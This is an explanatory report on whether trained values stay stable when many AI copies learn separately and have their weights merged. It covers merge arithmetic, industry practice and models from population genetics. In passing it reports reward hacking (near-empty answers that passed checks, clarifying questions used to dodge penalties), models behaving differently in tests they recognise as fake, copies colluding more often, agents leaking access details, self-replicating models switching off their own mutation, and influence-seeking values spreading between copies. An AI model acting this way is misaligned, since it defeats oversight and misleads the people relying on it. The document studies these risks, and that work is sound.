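# Value stability when many AI copies share and merge learned weights

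## What does it mean for AI copies to share and merge what they learn?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts. The weights are stored in a file, so a developer can copy a trained model exactly. The copies can then learn from different data, and the developer can merge them by combining their weights arithmetically, most simply by averaging. If the copies learned and merged repeatedly, a skill that one copy picked up could reach all the others at the next merge. Each merge would also change the weights that hold the original model's values, such as honesty or unwillingness to help with harm. Value stability is the degree to which those values stay as the original training left them. The theory comes largely from population genetics and the study of cultural evolution, and most of the evidence comes from experiments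 on skills.

### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

Developers first train a language model at length on text, and each adjustment of the weights makes the model slightly better at predicting the next word or word fragment. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of material. This can be example answers, or tasks on which a score rewards good attempts, which is called reinforcement learning. Developers do most of their deliberate shaping of a model's conduct during fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model keeps nearly everything from its base model, and the difference between their weights is fairly small.

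Copying a model takes no training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of open models. The largest has about 375 billion weights in 758 gigabytes of files, and anyone who downloads those files has the same model as the team.

Fine-tuning all of those weights for every new task takes a lot of computing power, so developers often train an adapter instead, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *Merge before Forget* (2025) describes LoRA as injecting two small trainable matrices, A and B, into the pretrained model. Their product is a correction to one of the model's large weight matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds almost 16.8 million numbers, while two LoRA matrices of width 8 hold 65,536 in total. The developer can store the adapter as a separate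 file, swap it for another, or add the correction to the base weights permanently.

### One generation of a fleet

A generation is one full cycle: copy the model, let the copies learn separately, merge them, and redeploy the version that scores best. Engineers at T-Tech have come close to running one on a live service. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built a single model for more than 200 applications inside the company. They took Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, fine-tuned it on a mixture of everything they needed, and made three copies. They then trained each copy by reinforcement learning with a different reward: one for good general answers, one for following instructions to the letter, and one for correct function calling, which means writing the commands that operate other software. About a fifth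 of the general copy's training material came from logs of real requests, for which a larger model wrote new answers.

Training the copies separately produced unintended habits. The instruction-following copy drifted into minimal, empty answers that passed the automatic checks, so the engineers corrected its reward. The function-calling copy could earn reward by issuing a command whenever it was in doubt, so they corrected its training data. Without those corrections, they would have merged the bad habits along with the skills.

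The engineers combined the copies using SLERP, a variant of averaging that follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. They scored the candidates on tests built partly from the company's own traffic. (Selection can play a much larger part, as in population-based training, where the best scorers replace the worst throughout the run.) Six months after release, the merged model handled half of the platform's traffic, or 116 million requests a month, and those requests can supply the next round of logs.

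Tsymboi and colleagues trained three copies instead of one because joint training had improved some skills at the expense of others. In a trial on a smaller model, training on instruction following and function calling together raised the instruction-following score from 0.731 to 0.801 but lowered the function-calling score from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding the general reward raised function calling again but reduced instruction following to 0.687, below where it had started. Training separate copies avoids these conflicts during training, but they must then be resolved in the merge. The team describes the model as cheap enough to update every production cycle. However, they report only one generation, which started from the public Qwen model rather than an earlier merge, so their results cannot show what builds up over many generations.

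### The arithmetic of merging

The standard notation starts from the difference that fine-tuning makes. Write θ₀ for the weights of the base model and θᵢ for the weights of copy i after it has learned. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, define the copy's task vector as

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

and the merged model is the base plus a combination of the task vectors:

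$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

The coefficients λᵢ set how much each copy counts, and the developer chooses them. Take a toy model with two weights and three copies.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 | |
| Copy A | 1.3 | 2.0 | (0.3, 0) |
| Copy B | 1.6 | 2.0 | (0.6, 0) |
| Copy C | 1.3 | 2.9 | (0.3, 0.9) |
| Merged, each λ = 1/3 | 1.4 | 2.3 | (0.4, 0.3) |

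When the coefficients add up to one, the formula gives the same result as averaging the copies directly. All three copies had raised the first weight, so the merged model keeps the average rise. Only copy C had changed the second weight, so its change of 0.9 shrinks to 0.3. This shrinkage threatens any value that few copies hold. Setting every coefficient to 1 would preserve C's full change, bringing the second weight to 2.9, but it would also raise the first weight to 2.2, higher than in any copy.

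In real models, training often changes weights in one copy that stay the same in the others. Yuan and colleagues compared three agents trained from the same model with 7 billion weights. Reinforcement learning had changed 3.2% of the weights in a coding agent, 46.2% in a tool-use agent and 54.3% in an agent for long documents. In the last two, more than 40% of the changed weights had not changed in either of the other agents.

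Averaging the weights of two networks can fail because the order of a network's hidden units (the intermediate quantities it computes) is arbitrary. If one network detects edges with its first unit and colours with its second, and another does the reverse, their average has two units that each do half of both jobs. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why copies of one model avoid this problem. Fine-tuning leaves each unit in the role it had in the shared base, so the weights of different copies correspond. It also moves the weights only a short way, and the copies usually stay in one basin, a connected region where the training error is low. For two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the error at the midpoint exceeds the average of their two errors by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the error surface curves, so doubling the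 distance between the models quadruples this bound. The K2 Team's experts had stayed close to their base, with the main directions of their weight matrices typically turned by only 1.6 to 3.8 degrees. The bound applies only to the error measured in training, so a value outside that measure can shift while the error stays low.

### Copying, averaging, routing and imitation

Averaging is one of four ways a model can pass on what it has learned. Plain copying transfers everything unchanged, but the copies don't learn from each other's experience. Averaging combines the copies into one model that keeps some of what each learned.

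Routing keeps the specialists separate and sends each input to the one that suits it. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) picks several adapters for each input and adds up their outputs, and contrasts this with fusing the adapters' weights into a single update. Adding outputs leaves every adapter intact. A cautious disposition in one specialist would then keep its full strength but have no effect on inputs that the router sends elsewhere. *Open-MOPD* (2026) cites a hybrid method that turns parts of separately trained experts into the routed layers of one larger network.

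The remaining way is distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). The student never receives the teacher's weights, so the two need not share an ancestor. It learns from whatever information the teacher's outputs contain. *Open-MOPD* studies one student with several expert teachers. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) trains a student on saved records of expert models at work, on the grounds that merging often gives weaker results and that having teachers grade a student's new attempts takes too many resources on long tasks.

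Robots can learn by imitation in the same way. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pooled recordings of their attempts, and a central system trained one shared policy (the network that chooses the robot's movements) on the successful ones. It used failures only to choose which successes to train on more. This combined the robots' experience without averaging any weights. After the fleet received the updated policy, success at packaging a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

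### What counts as a trained value

A trained value is a disposition that a model acquires in training and shows in its behaviour on test questions. Researchers can measure this behaviour, so the definition is useful even though it leaves open whether the model has anything like a conviction.

Safety tests mostly measure the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A high rate proves little by itself, since a model that refuses everything scores perfectly. Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, treats refusing too much and refusing too little as separate errors in its technical report *Command A* (2025). It divided its safety data into cases where the model should refuse and cases where it should answer. Training on example answers did more to make the model safe, while training on pairs of better and worse answers did more to limit needless refusals. A merge could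 therefore leave the refusal rate on harmful requests unchanged while making the model refuse far more harmless ones. Refusal rates also don't measure behavior that no request prompts, such as whether a model admits a mistake halfway through a long job.

Researchers can also ask a model directly which of two outcomes it prefers, or what it would do in some situation. These questions take little effort and test values that refusals don't. But the answers are also trained outputs, so fine-tuning can teach a model to give the approved answer without changing how it acts when given tools and a task.

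Test scenarios come closer to measuring how a model behaves. The researcher gives the model a task and a chance to cheat in a staged situation, then records its choices. But Federico Cassano, a researcher at the coding company Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell when an environment is fake and behave differently in it.

Observers can also misread the cause of a recorded choice. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a stage when Composer, Cursor's model, put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. It did this because the reward penalised bad code but never penalised a question, and without a correction it would have edited less and less. An observer would have called the behaviour prudent, and a scenario that scored prudence would have given it good marks.

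All of these measurements describe the weights as they were on the day of the test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that later learning changes the same weights that hold the safety training. Once a fleet merges its weights, earlier test results describe a different model from the one now in use.

### Who merges weights in late 2026

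Merging is now an ordinary step in building language models, and Command A is the best-documented commercial case. Cohere trained six experts from one instruction-following model, one each for code, safety, mathematics, languages, long documents, and answering from retrieved sources. It merged them by weighted averaging, trained six new experts from the merged model using preferences and rewards, and merged again. Both rounds took place inside the laboratory.

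The engineers tried more elaborate formulas, found no significant gain, and searched for the coefficients by hand. Raising an expert's coefficient usually improved performance in its own domain, but the losses in other domains were much harder to predict. Some experts damaged others, so the engineers ran merges with one expert left out to identify which ones. They also mixed a little data from every domain into each expert's training to keep the experts compatible. They concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than any single expert's peak performance.

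Cohere also did not rely on merging alone to produce good conduct. Although both merges included a safety expert model, Cohere added a last round of training to repair the side effects of merging and fit the model to human preferences. This round did more than any other step to make the model's answers safe and helpful. It is unclear whether Cohere still works this way, because *Introducing Command A+* (2026), its announcement of the successor model, does not mention merging.

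More recently, the K2 Team trained five experts by reinforcement learning and merged them in a few minutes. For most of the weights, it used a rule from Yuan and colleagues that averages each weight only over the experts that changed it. In the toy model, that rule would have kept copy C's 2.9.

| What the test covers | Base | Expert | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
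| Bank customer service (τ³-Banking) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| Professional tasks (GDPval) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Avoiding made-up answers (Omniscience) | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 |

The merged model lost about a third of the banking expert's gain and matched or beat the experts on the other tests shown. Only the last row measures something close to a value. That result improved more in the merged model than in the expert the team had trained for it, which is encouraging but comes from one merge and one test. None of the five experts specialized in safety.

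Yuan and colleagues cite UI-TARS-2, an industrial agent whose developers trained specialist models separately and then merged them. Hobbyists and small teams also merge models. According to Song and Zheng, merged models have reached the top of the public Open LLM Leaderboard, and a free toolkit, MergeKit, lets anyone with the model files merge them.

Merging robot policies is still at the research stage. In *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined policies that had learned 50 simulated tasks separately. They note that repeatedly taking a plain average of the policies amounts to federated averaging, a method for learning from data that stays on separate devices. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) averages a robot policy with an earlier version of itself, which helps the policy cope with unfamiliar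 conditions.

*HydraOpt* (2025) describes a separate adapter for each task as standard practice on phones and similar devices. Merging these adapters to save storage is a research idea that both *HydraOpt* and *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) pursue. A fleet that learned continually would have to merge adapters one after another, which *Merge before Forget* described as still underexplored at the end of 2025.

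None of these language-model developers merges what copies learn while people use them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says that the weights of the most capable models are generally frozen once the models are in service, so praise or complaints in a chat do not change them. Conversations can still shape a later model. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company will use consumers' chats and coding sessions to improve its models if the consumer allows it or a safety review flags the material. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* says that this does not apply to business customers.

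Cursor has the fastest loop of this kind. It gathers users' responses to Composer, adjusts the weights, runs its tests and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson and colleagues report that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups as a result. But Cursor trains one central model, and the copies that serve its users do not learn separately.

Developers of large language models already merge expert models from their own training runs and train central models on users' data. For these models, giving every user or company a copy that learns on the job and repeatedly merging those copies is still only a proposal.

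## If a copy is exact, how could values change?

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses exact copying to argue that an AI system's values could last almost indefinitely. It examines whether advanced AI could keep an institution's goals fixed for millions or billions of years, and concludes that such an institution could become so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt it. If the same reasoning applies to a fleet of learning copies, the fleet's values should stay stable almost by default.

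### The case for permanence

The argument, laid out in full, has four premises:

1. A file can hold complex values, because an AI system's weights determine how it behaves.
2. Computers can find and repair errors in the file faster than the errors build up.
3. Copies in distant places protect the file against fires, earthquakes and careless deletion.
4. The system that acts in the future runs on that same file.

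Formation Research, a group that studies how bad arrangements could become permanent, endorses the argument and lists its components as digital storage, error correction and distribution. But the argument requires the future system to run on the same file, and a fleet whose copies keep learning does not.

The other premises are strong. Human institutions lose their goals partly because the people in them have to be replaced. Formation Research gives the example of North Korea, whose regime tried to keep its ideology intact but changed with each new leader's personality, health and competence. Software can also be copied exactly and restored to an earlier state, and Tomasik points out in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that people can do neither with their brains.

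A rough calculation gives an idea of how far error correction can go. Suppose that each stored bit has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, and that somebody wants to keep the K2 Team's 758-gigabyte model for a billion years. In a single copy, the average bit would flip three or four times and the file would turn to noise. With three copies, a computer can compare them every day and reset any bit that disagrees with the other two. An error then survives only if the same bit flips in two copies on one day, which would leave about 660 wrong bits out of six trillion. With five copies, three have to flip together, and there are ten ways to pick three copies out of five. The expected number of wrong bits in the whole file is

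$$10 \times (10^{-11})^3 \times (3.65 \times 10^{11}\ \text{days}) \times (6.06 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}) \approx 2 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about one chance in 45 million of a single error. The calculation assumes that somebody maintains the hardware and that errors strike the copies independently. Independence is a reasonable assumption for stray bit flips, and keeping the copies far apart extends it to larger accidents.

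An AI system might also help protect its own goals. Tomasik cites computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's argument that an agent that loves books has a strong reason to stop anyone from turning it into one that burns them. Tomasik also compares stable goals to a hole on a golf course. A ball rolling at random may eventually drop in, and then it stays there until something knocks it out.

### The file and the system that runs

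If a system kept its goals in a separate part, it could learn new facts and skills while error correction protected that part from change. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, calls goals kept this way "protected values". The parts that encode them would be small, modular, stored in several copies and insulated from changes elsewhere. Even then, Hanson expects competition to change which values are common, since some AI systems would gain influence over others.

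In present neural networks, new learning changes the same weights that hold the safety training, so there is no separate part that holds the values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that humans seem to spread their values across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and that new experiences could occasionally shift the values of an AI built the same way.

The owner of a fleet can therefore preserve the original file for as long as the argument implies, but the working copies will soon have different weights because they learn. Stopping them from learning would preserve their values, but they would also miss every new skill, which defeats the purpose of the fleet.

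Repeated updates also give rare failures many chances to occur. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI which cannot prove its changes correct is bound to go wrong over a billion successive self-modifications, because each has an independent chance of failure. If that chance were one in a million, a billion changes would cause about a thousand failures. Yudkowsky's remedy is to prove the changes correct, which Tomasik thinks is extremely hard for learned networks. But the argument depends on failures staying in place. If a test caught most of them and the developer undid those updates, the odds would be much better.

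### Routes from learning to different goals

Continual learning is learning that continues after a model's release. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of forum essays by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, examines what it would mean for agents built on large language models. One essay, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways continual learning could change a model's goals.

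The simplest reason values could change is that the developer no longer chooses the training data. Before release, a company can remove tasks that reward bad conduct and add examples of good conduct. After release, the model learns to do well at whatever job its users give it. Subramani and colleagues compare this with how work can change people. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and those who sell for a living often get better at manipulation. In a mild case of a model adapting to its reward in a way nobody intended, Cursor's Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions.

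Reflection could also change goals. AI researcher Richard Ngo calls it "value systematization" when an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian has done this. Subramani and colleagues think a model might do the same when its goals conflict, when it meets a situation in which human preferences give no clear answer, or when its picture of the world changes. Developers may even encourage such reflection. Anthropic, for example, writes in its constitution for its model Claude that it hopes Claude will endorse its values after careful reflection. A continual learner can keep the conclusions it reaches, whereas a chatbot without memory loses them when the conversation ends. This route is the most speculative of the three. Subramani and colleagues argue for it but report no experiment,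 and they acknowledge that several other researchers disagree about what would trigger it.

Values could also spread from one copy to another, which the essay calls memetic spread. At present, a chatbot can pass on a persona only by persuading a human to carry the text elsewhere, but copies that share a memory or merge their weights can pass values on directly. Alex Mallen, whose argument the essay reports, worries most about values that favour gaining long-term influence, because a copy that holds them has a motive to pass them on. The routes can also combine. For example, a copy might pick up a bad habit from its job, turn it into a general goal by reflecting on it, and then pass that goal to the rest of the fleet.

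How serious any of this becomes depends on the kind of update. Subramani and colleagues draw three distinctions, each a matter of degree:

| Safer end | Riskier end | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Unbounded | How far the agent can move from the version that testers examined |
| Legible | Inscrutable | Whether people can read what the agent has learned |
| Individual | Shared | Whether one copy's learning reaches the others |

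Merging weights is riskier for a fleet because it spreads changes across the copies, and those changes are usually hard to interpret. A developer can still limit the changes, for instance by capping how far the weights may move. Plain-text notes are easier to inspect and delete, but an agent can copy a text file far more easily than it can steal a set of weights.

Continual learning lets users pull values away from the original, but it also lets a developer push them back. A developer who sees a copy behave badly in a new situation could retrain it quickly. The essay's hypothetical example is a small amount of character training before each daily redeployment. Whether these corrections would keep up with the changes from users is an empirical question, and Subramani and colleagues caution that a method that teaches skills well may not teach conduct well.

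### Changed behaviour from unchanged weights

Even a model whose weights stay exactly the same can lose a trained habit if it keeps a record of its experience. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, used reinforcement learning to encourage a small model, Qwen3-4B, to call a coding tool on mathematics problems. They then gave it easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool, and put the record of those successes at the start of its next prompt. After five rounds, the share of hard problems on which it used the tool had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on hard problems had fallen from 59.2% to 45.2%.

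A version of the model without this extra training also used the tool less over the five rounds, falling from 45.2% to 24.8%. The trained model ended up below the untrained one, so the trained preference had done more than fade. But this was a narrow preference for a tool, and the result doesn't show how quickly honesty would decline. Since the weights had not changed, deleting the record would restore the original behaviour.

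Han and colleagues also let eight copies of a larger model read a shared history. Each copy chose whether to collude, and collusion was rewarded only if enough others joined in. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion had cut the initial rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but over three rounds the copies saw collusion succeed and colluded more often. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed, which discouraged further ones.

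*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of conduct. It pairs each AI assistant that can rewrite its own instructions, memory procedures or reusable tools with one that cannot. In one example, an assistant learned from a user's feedback to give fuller information, and later disclosed access details that the recipient did not need. Across three recent models, the learning assistants completed more of the later tasks than their unchanged partners in all but one comparison, but in every setting they also had safety failures that those partners avoided. The researchers had searched for task sequences that would bring out such failures, and kept only safety tests that the unchanged assistant passed. The results therefore show that useful learning can cause unsafe conduct, but they don't provide an estimate of how often it does.

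### A population that stopped its own mutation

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Arend Hintze (2026), who works on artificial life at Dalarna University, studied the opposite arrangement, in which offspring inherit only the weights, which do change. He treated a language model's weights as its genome. The model had 10,761 weights and had memorized a single 2,030-byte text, most of which was a program. When run in a sandbox, the program copied the model's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as a child.

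The rest of the text was a table of moves for a simple game in which the player must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The ancestor handled 40 of 80 trials correctly. A model that handled *c* trials correctly had a fitness of 1.2 to the power *c*, so each extra success raised its expected number of children by 20%. A model whose program no longer ran had a fitness of zero. A mutation therefore affected a model's fitness only if it changed the text the model wrote.

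Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. Each population had 100 models and ran for up to 5,000 generations. The rates look tiny, but the chance applies to every weight separately, and multiplying it by 10,761 gives the effect on a whole child:

| Chance that a given weight changes | Average weights changed per child | Children with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | 0.03 | 97% |
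| 10 in a million | 0.11 | 90% |
| 30 in a million | 0.32 | 72% |
| 100 in a million | 1.08 | 34% |

At the highest rate, most populations died out, which biologists call mutational meltdown. In a small population that reproduces without sex, harmful mutations can accumulate faster than selection removes them, and once the last undamaged line is gone, selection can act only on damaged ones. Here the copying program took up 1,430 of the text's 2,030 bytes, so most mutations that changed the text hit that program. At the lower rates, the share of working models fell more slowly.

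At every rate, the models that still worked improved only from 50% of trials correct to an average of 57 to 60%, and no population came close to a perfect score. The game was solvable, since Hintze had found a perfect table in 107 steps in another experiment, where the model passed on a text instead of its weights and concentrated the changes on the table. The new experiment was harder because a single process of random change altered both the table and the copying program.

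Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate survived but stopped evolving. For 20 generations, every child had exactly the same weights as its parent. The mutation rate setting was intact, but nearly every working model now wrote "#0" in the middle of the line of code that mutated the weights. Python ignores everything after "#" on a line, so the program still copied the weights but no longer altered them. The same edit arose separately in all 12 populations.

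### Why selection favoured exact copies

An exact copier loses no children to mutations that break their programs. Suppose that two models play the game equally well, but one copies itself exactly while mutation ruins one in ten of the other's children. Each generation, the exact copier's line grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, relative to its rival's. The factor is about eight after 20 generations and nearly 200 after 50. The rival could overcome this disadvantage only through a mutation that improved its play, and such mutations were rare. Exact copying helps most where mutation does the most damage, which fits with all 12 cases having arisen at the highest mutation rate.

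Selection also lowers mutation rates in organisms, but Hintze explains that random drift and the resources needed for accurate copying keep those rates above zero. A program can set its rate to exactly zero. It then reaches the state Tomasik compares to a hole on a golf course, where no variation is left and nothing inside the population can restart evolution.

Hintze tried to prevent this by giving a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent, but this did not produce steady adaptation. All 80 further populations, 20 at each rate, died out, either through meltdown or because too few children differed from their parents.

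The 12 frozen populations partly support the view that a fleet's values would be permanent. They show that exact copying can arise and take over without anyone designing it, and such copying would preserve a value along with everything else in the weights. But these populations had also stopped improving at a game they played badly. No developer would keep a fleet in that state, and a developer who wanted new skills would turn learning back on.

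### Random changes and gradient training

Hintze's mutations are a poor model of how a copy learns. A mutation changes a weight by a random amount, regardless of the result. Gradient training, the usual method for neural networks, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error on the current examples, then moves every weight slightly in that direction. This is far better than random mutation at improving a skill without breaking the network. Formation Research suggests adding random noise to the weights to loosen a harmful permanent regime, but expects the noise to make most systems less capable. Meltdown is therefore a weak guide to how well a fleet's skills would survive.

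Directed change, however, poses a risk to values that random change does not. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that when developers keep fine-tuning a safety-trained model, the examples that most damage its safety behaviour tend to produce large gradients, because the model's predictions are far from the answers in the training data. The proposed explanation is that these examples pull the model back towards its state before safety training, when it had learned from text that mostly lacked safety restraints. Training on examples with moderate gradients preserved more of the safety behaviour in three model families.

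A consistent pull also defeats the repair that works for stored files. If a bit flips in one of five copies of a file, comparing them exposes the error because the other four still agree. But if five copies of a model learn from similar users under similar rewards, all five may move in the same direction, and comparing them would show no disagreement. Averaging would also keep the change, just as the merged toy model kept the increase in the weight that had risen in all three copies. Only a comparison with something outside the fleet, such as a saved original, would reveal the change.

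Hintze describes, but did not test, a way of reproducing that is much closer to what a learning fleet does. A model copies its weights exactly, then fine-tunes the copy on text that the copy also inherits. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian", after the old theory that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

### Copying fidelity and stability under learning

The word "preservation" covers two properties that need to be measured separately. Copying fidelity is how closely a copied file matches its source. Stability under learning is how closely a model's trained values match the original's after the model has learned something new. Digital storage makes copying fidelity nearly perfect, so the case for permanence is convincing for copying. It gives no reason to expect stability under learning, because any change in values from learning happens after the copy is made.

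A developer can confirm in seconds that a copy is exact by comparing checksums, short numbers calculated from each file that will almost certainly differ if any bit does. Checksums can't show whether values stay stable as a model learns, because every useful update changes the file. The developer has to test the new model's behaviour, which is difficult. Exact copying helps with these tests by preserving the original, so testers can ask it the same questions as its descendant a hundred generations later.

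## What keeps a trait in a population that learns from itself?

If every copy in a fleet starts out with a value, the share that still has it after a hundred generations depends first on how reliably each generation passes it on. Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how skills and customs change as people and animals learn from one another, have worked out much of the math. Their basic quantity is transmission fidelity, the probability that a learner ends up with the same trait as the individual it learned from. A fleet copies its files perfectly, but the copies then keep learning, so its fidelity is the probability that a copy still has the trait when the generation ends.

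### One teacher or several

Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, used mathematical models to ask when a tradition can last among animals. In the simplest model, each learner copies one randomly chosen member of the previous generation. If a share *x* of that generation has the trait and the fidelity is *a*, a share *ax* of the next generation has it. After *t* generations the share is

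$$x_t = x_0\,a^t$$

If everyone has the trait at the start, this gives:

| Fidelity | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically none |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The trait dies out at any fidelity below 1. Extra lessons from the same teacher slow the decline but cannot stop it, because a teacher without the trait cannot pass it on.

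Enquist and colleagues considered whether a survival advantage could make up for losses from imperfect copying. At a fidelity of 0.9, the trait would have to lengthen its carriers' lives by more than 11% to persist at all, and by 111% to stay in 90% of the population. Such advantages are very rare in nature, and so is a fidelity of 0.9. Even birdsong, one of the most accurately copied animal traditions, has an error rate of 15 to 25% per generation.

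Learners could also rediscover the trait by themselves. If a learner who has failed to pick it up from others finds it alone with probability *r*, the share settles at

$$x = \frac{r}{1 - a(1 - r)}$$

With a fidelity of 0.9, keeping the trait in 90% of the population takes an *r* of 0.47, so nearly half the population would have the trait without any teaching. In a fleet, a developer could retrain copies that have lost a value instead of relying on them to rediscover it. High fidelity makes this much easier. At 0.99, retraining only has to work on one in ten of those copies to keep the value in 92% of the fleet.

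The results change when each learner has *k* different teachers and any one of them can pass the trait on. A given teacher fails to do so with probability 1 − *ax*, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *ax*)<sup>k</sup>, so the next generation's share is

$$x' = 1 - (1 - ax)^k$$

While the trait is rare, this is close to *kax*, so the trait spreads if *ka* is greater than 1 and dies out otherwise. With two teachers and a fidelity of 0.9, *ka* is 1.8. Setting *x′* equal to *x* gives *x* = 1.8*x* − 0.81*x*², so the share settles at 0.8/0.81, or nearly 99%. With one teacher, the same fidelity would leave 35% of the starting share after ten generations. With ten teachers, a fidelity of 0.23 is enough to keep the trait in 90% of the population.

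These results are for a very large population. In a small one, chance eventually removes any trait, but Enquist and colleagues found that the time this takes grows steeply with fidelity and population size. Near the threshold, a slight improvement in fidelity can make a short-lived tradition virtually permanent.

The same arithmetic applies to bad habits. With two teachers and a fidelity of 0.9, a habit that starts in 1% of the population reaches 93% after ten generations. The model also assumes that learners can pick up a trait but not its absence. This is reasonable for a skill such as cracking nuts, but less so for honesty, because a copy can learn deception from another copy as easily as honesty.

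Enquist and colleagues also simulated a population of 100 with six equally learnable versions of a trait. When learners had several teachers, one version often became dominant by luck, and going from one teacher to two produced most of that effect. Sharing what they learn could therefore make a fleet's copies more alike without determining which version of a value they end up with.

Forgetting makes persistence harder. Unlike a gene, a cultural trait can come and go within one lifetime. Its fate therefore depends on how well it is retained as well as how well it spreads, according to the abstract in Cognition and Culture's *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique*. If a fraction *f* of those who learn the trait lose it before they teach, it persists only when *ka*(1 − *f*) exceeds 1. In the example with two teachers, if this happens to a fifth of learners, the trait's final share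 falls from 99% to 68%.

A model that trains on text from several other models is fairly close to having several teachers, since any of them may supply examples of the trait. Averaging weights is more like blending inheritance, in which a child is the average of its parents, so a trait that few parents hold becomes weaker. So the *ka* rule does not show that a merge would keep such a trait.

### Losses through chance alone

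A population can lose traits even when no learner makes a mistake, because each generation learns from a limited number of examples and some traits may not appear in them. Biologists call this random drift and usually describe it with the Wright-Fisher model. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), Giorgio Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, applies the Wright-Fisher model to AI systems that learn from one another's output. He treats what an AI system has learned as a list of items, such as facts, skills or ways of behaving, each with a frequency. To make the next generation, the simulation draws *n* examples from the parent and gives the child the frequencies found among them. The "population" here is the set of training examples, so *n* is the number of examples, not the number of AI models.

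Diversity, *H*, is the probability that two random draws show different items. Suppose that somebody makes two draws from the child. With probability 1/*n*, both lead back to the same training example, so they must match. Otherwise they lead back to two separate draws from the parent, which differ with probability *H*. The child's expected diversity is therefore (1 − 1/*n*)*H*, and after *t* generations

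$$H_t = H_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

Suppose a model admits its mistakes in 90% of the relevant examples and hides them in 10%. The diversity, meaning the probability that two randomly drawn examples differ, is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1², or 0.18. If each generation trains on 200 of these examples, the average diversity across many lineages after 100 generations is 0.18 × 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.11. Drift doesn't change the average share of either habit, so in the long run hiding mistakes takes over in about 10% of lineages and disappears from the rest.

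Rare items are the most likely to disappear. An item with a frequency of 1% has a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 200, and an item at 0.1% has an 82% chance.

Large samples make drift very slow. With a million examples per generation, diversity takes about 693,000 generations to halve. But drift can also act on whole models. If a developer had 100 copies and in every generation replaced each with a duplicate of a randomly chosen one of the 100, differences between the copies would halve in about 69 generations.

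Drift cannot remove a value that every copy shows in every example, because no alternative exists to replace it. Drift matters once learning has introduced some variation, and it matters most for conduct that examples rarely show, such as admitting a mistake late in a long job. Trained networks also depart from the exact model. Gilestro found that some spread probability onto items they had never seen, which slowed the loss of variation, while others concentrated it on the most common items, which sped up the loss.

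### Fresh examples from a fixed source

Newcomers from outside can protect a small animal population from drift. In a lineage of models, fresh examples from a source that never changes can do the same. Gilestro adds *m* of them to the *n* inherited samples in each generation and calculates the level at which diversity settles. Writing *H*\* for the diversity of the source, the exact result is

$$H_{\text{eq}} = H^* \cdot \frac{m(2n + m - 1)}{n + 2nm + m^2}$$

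When fresh examples are a small minority, this is close to

$$H_{\text{eq}} \approx H^* \cdot \frac{2m}{2m + 1}$$

The inherited sample size *n* does not appear in the short formula. Two samples from the current generation can each be traced back through the samples that produced them. At each step back, the chance that the two meet in a single sample is about 1/*n*, and the chance that one of them is a fresh example is about 2*m*/*n*, since either could be. A fresh example therefore turns up first with odds of 2*m* to 1, in which case the two samples differ as much as two draws from the source. Increasing *n* makes both events rarer by the same factor, so the odds do not change.

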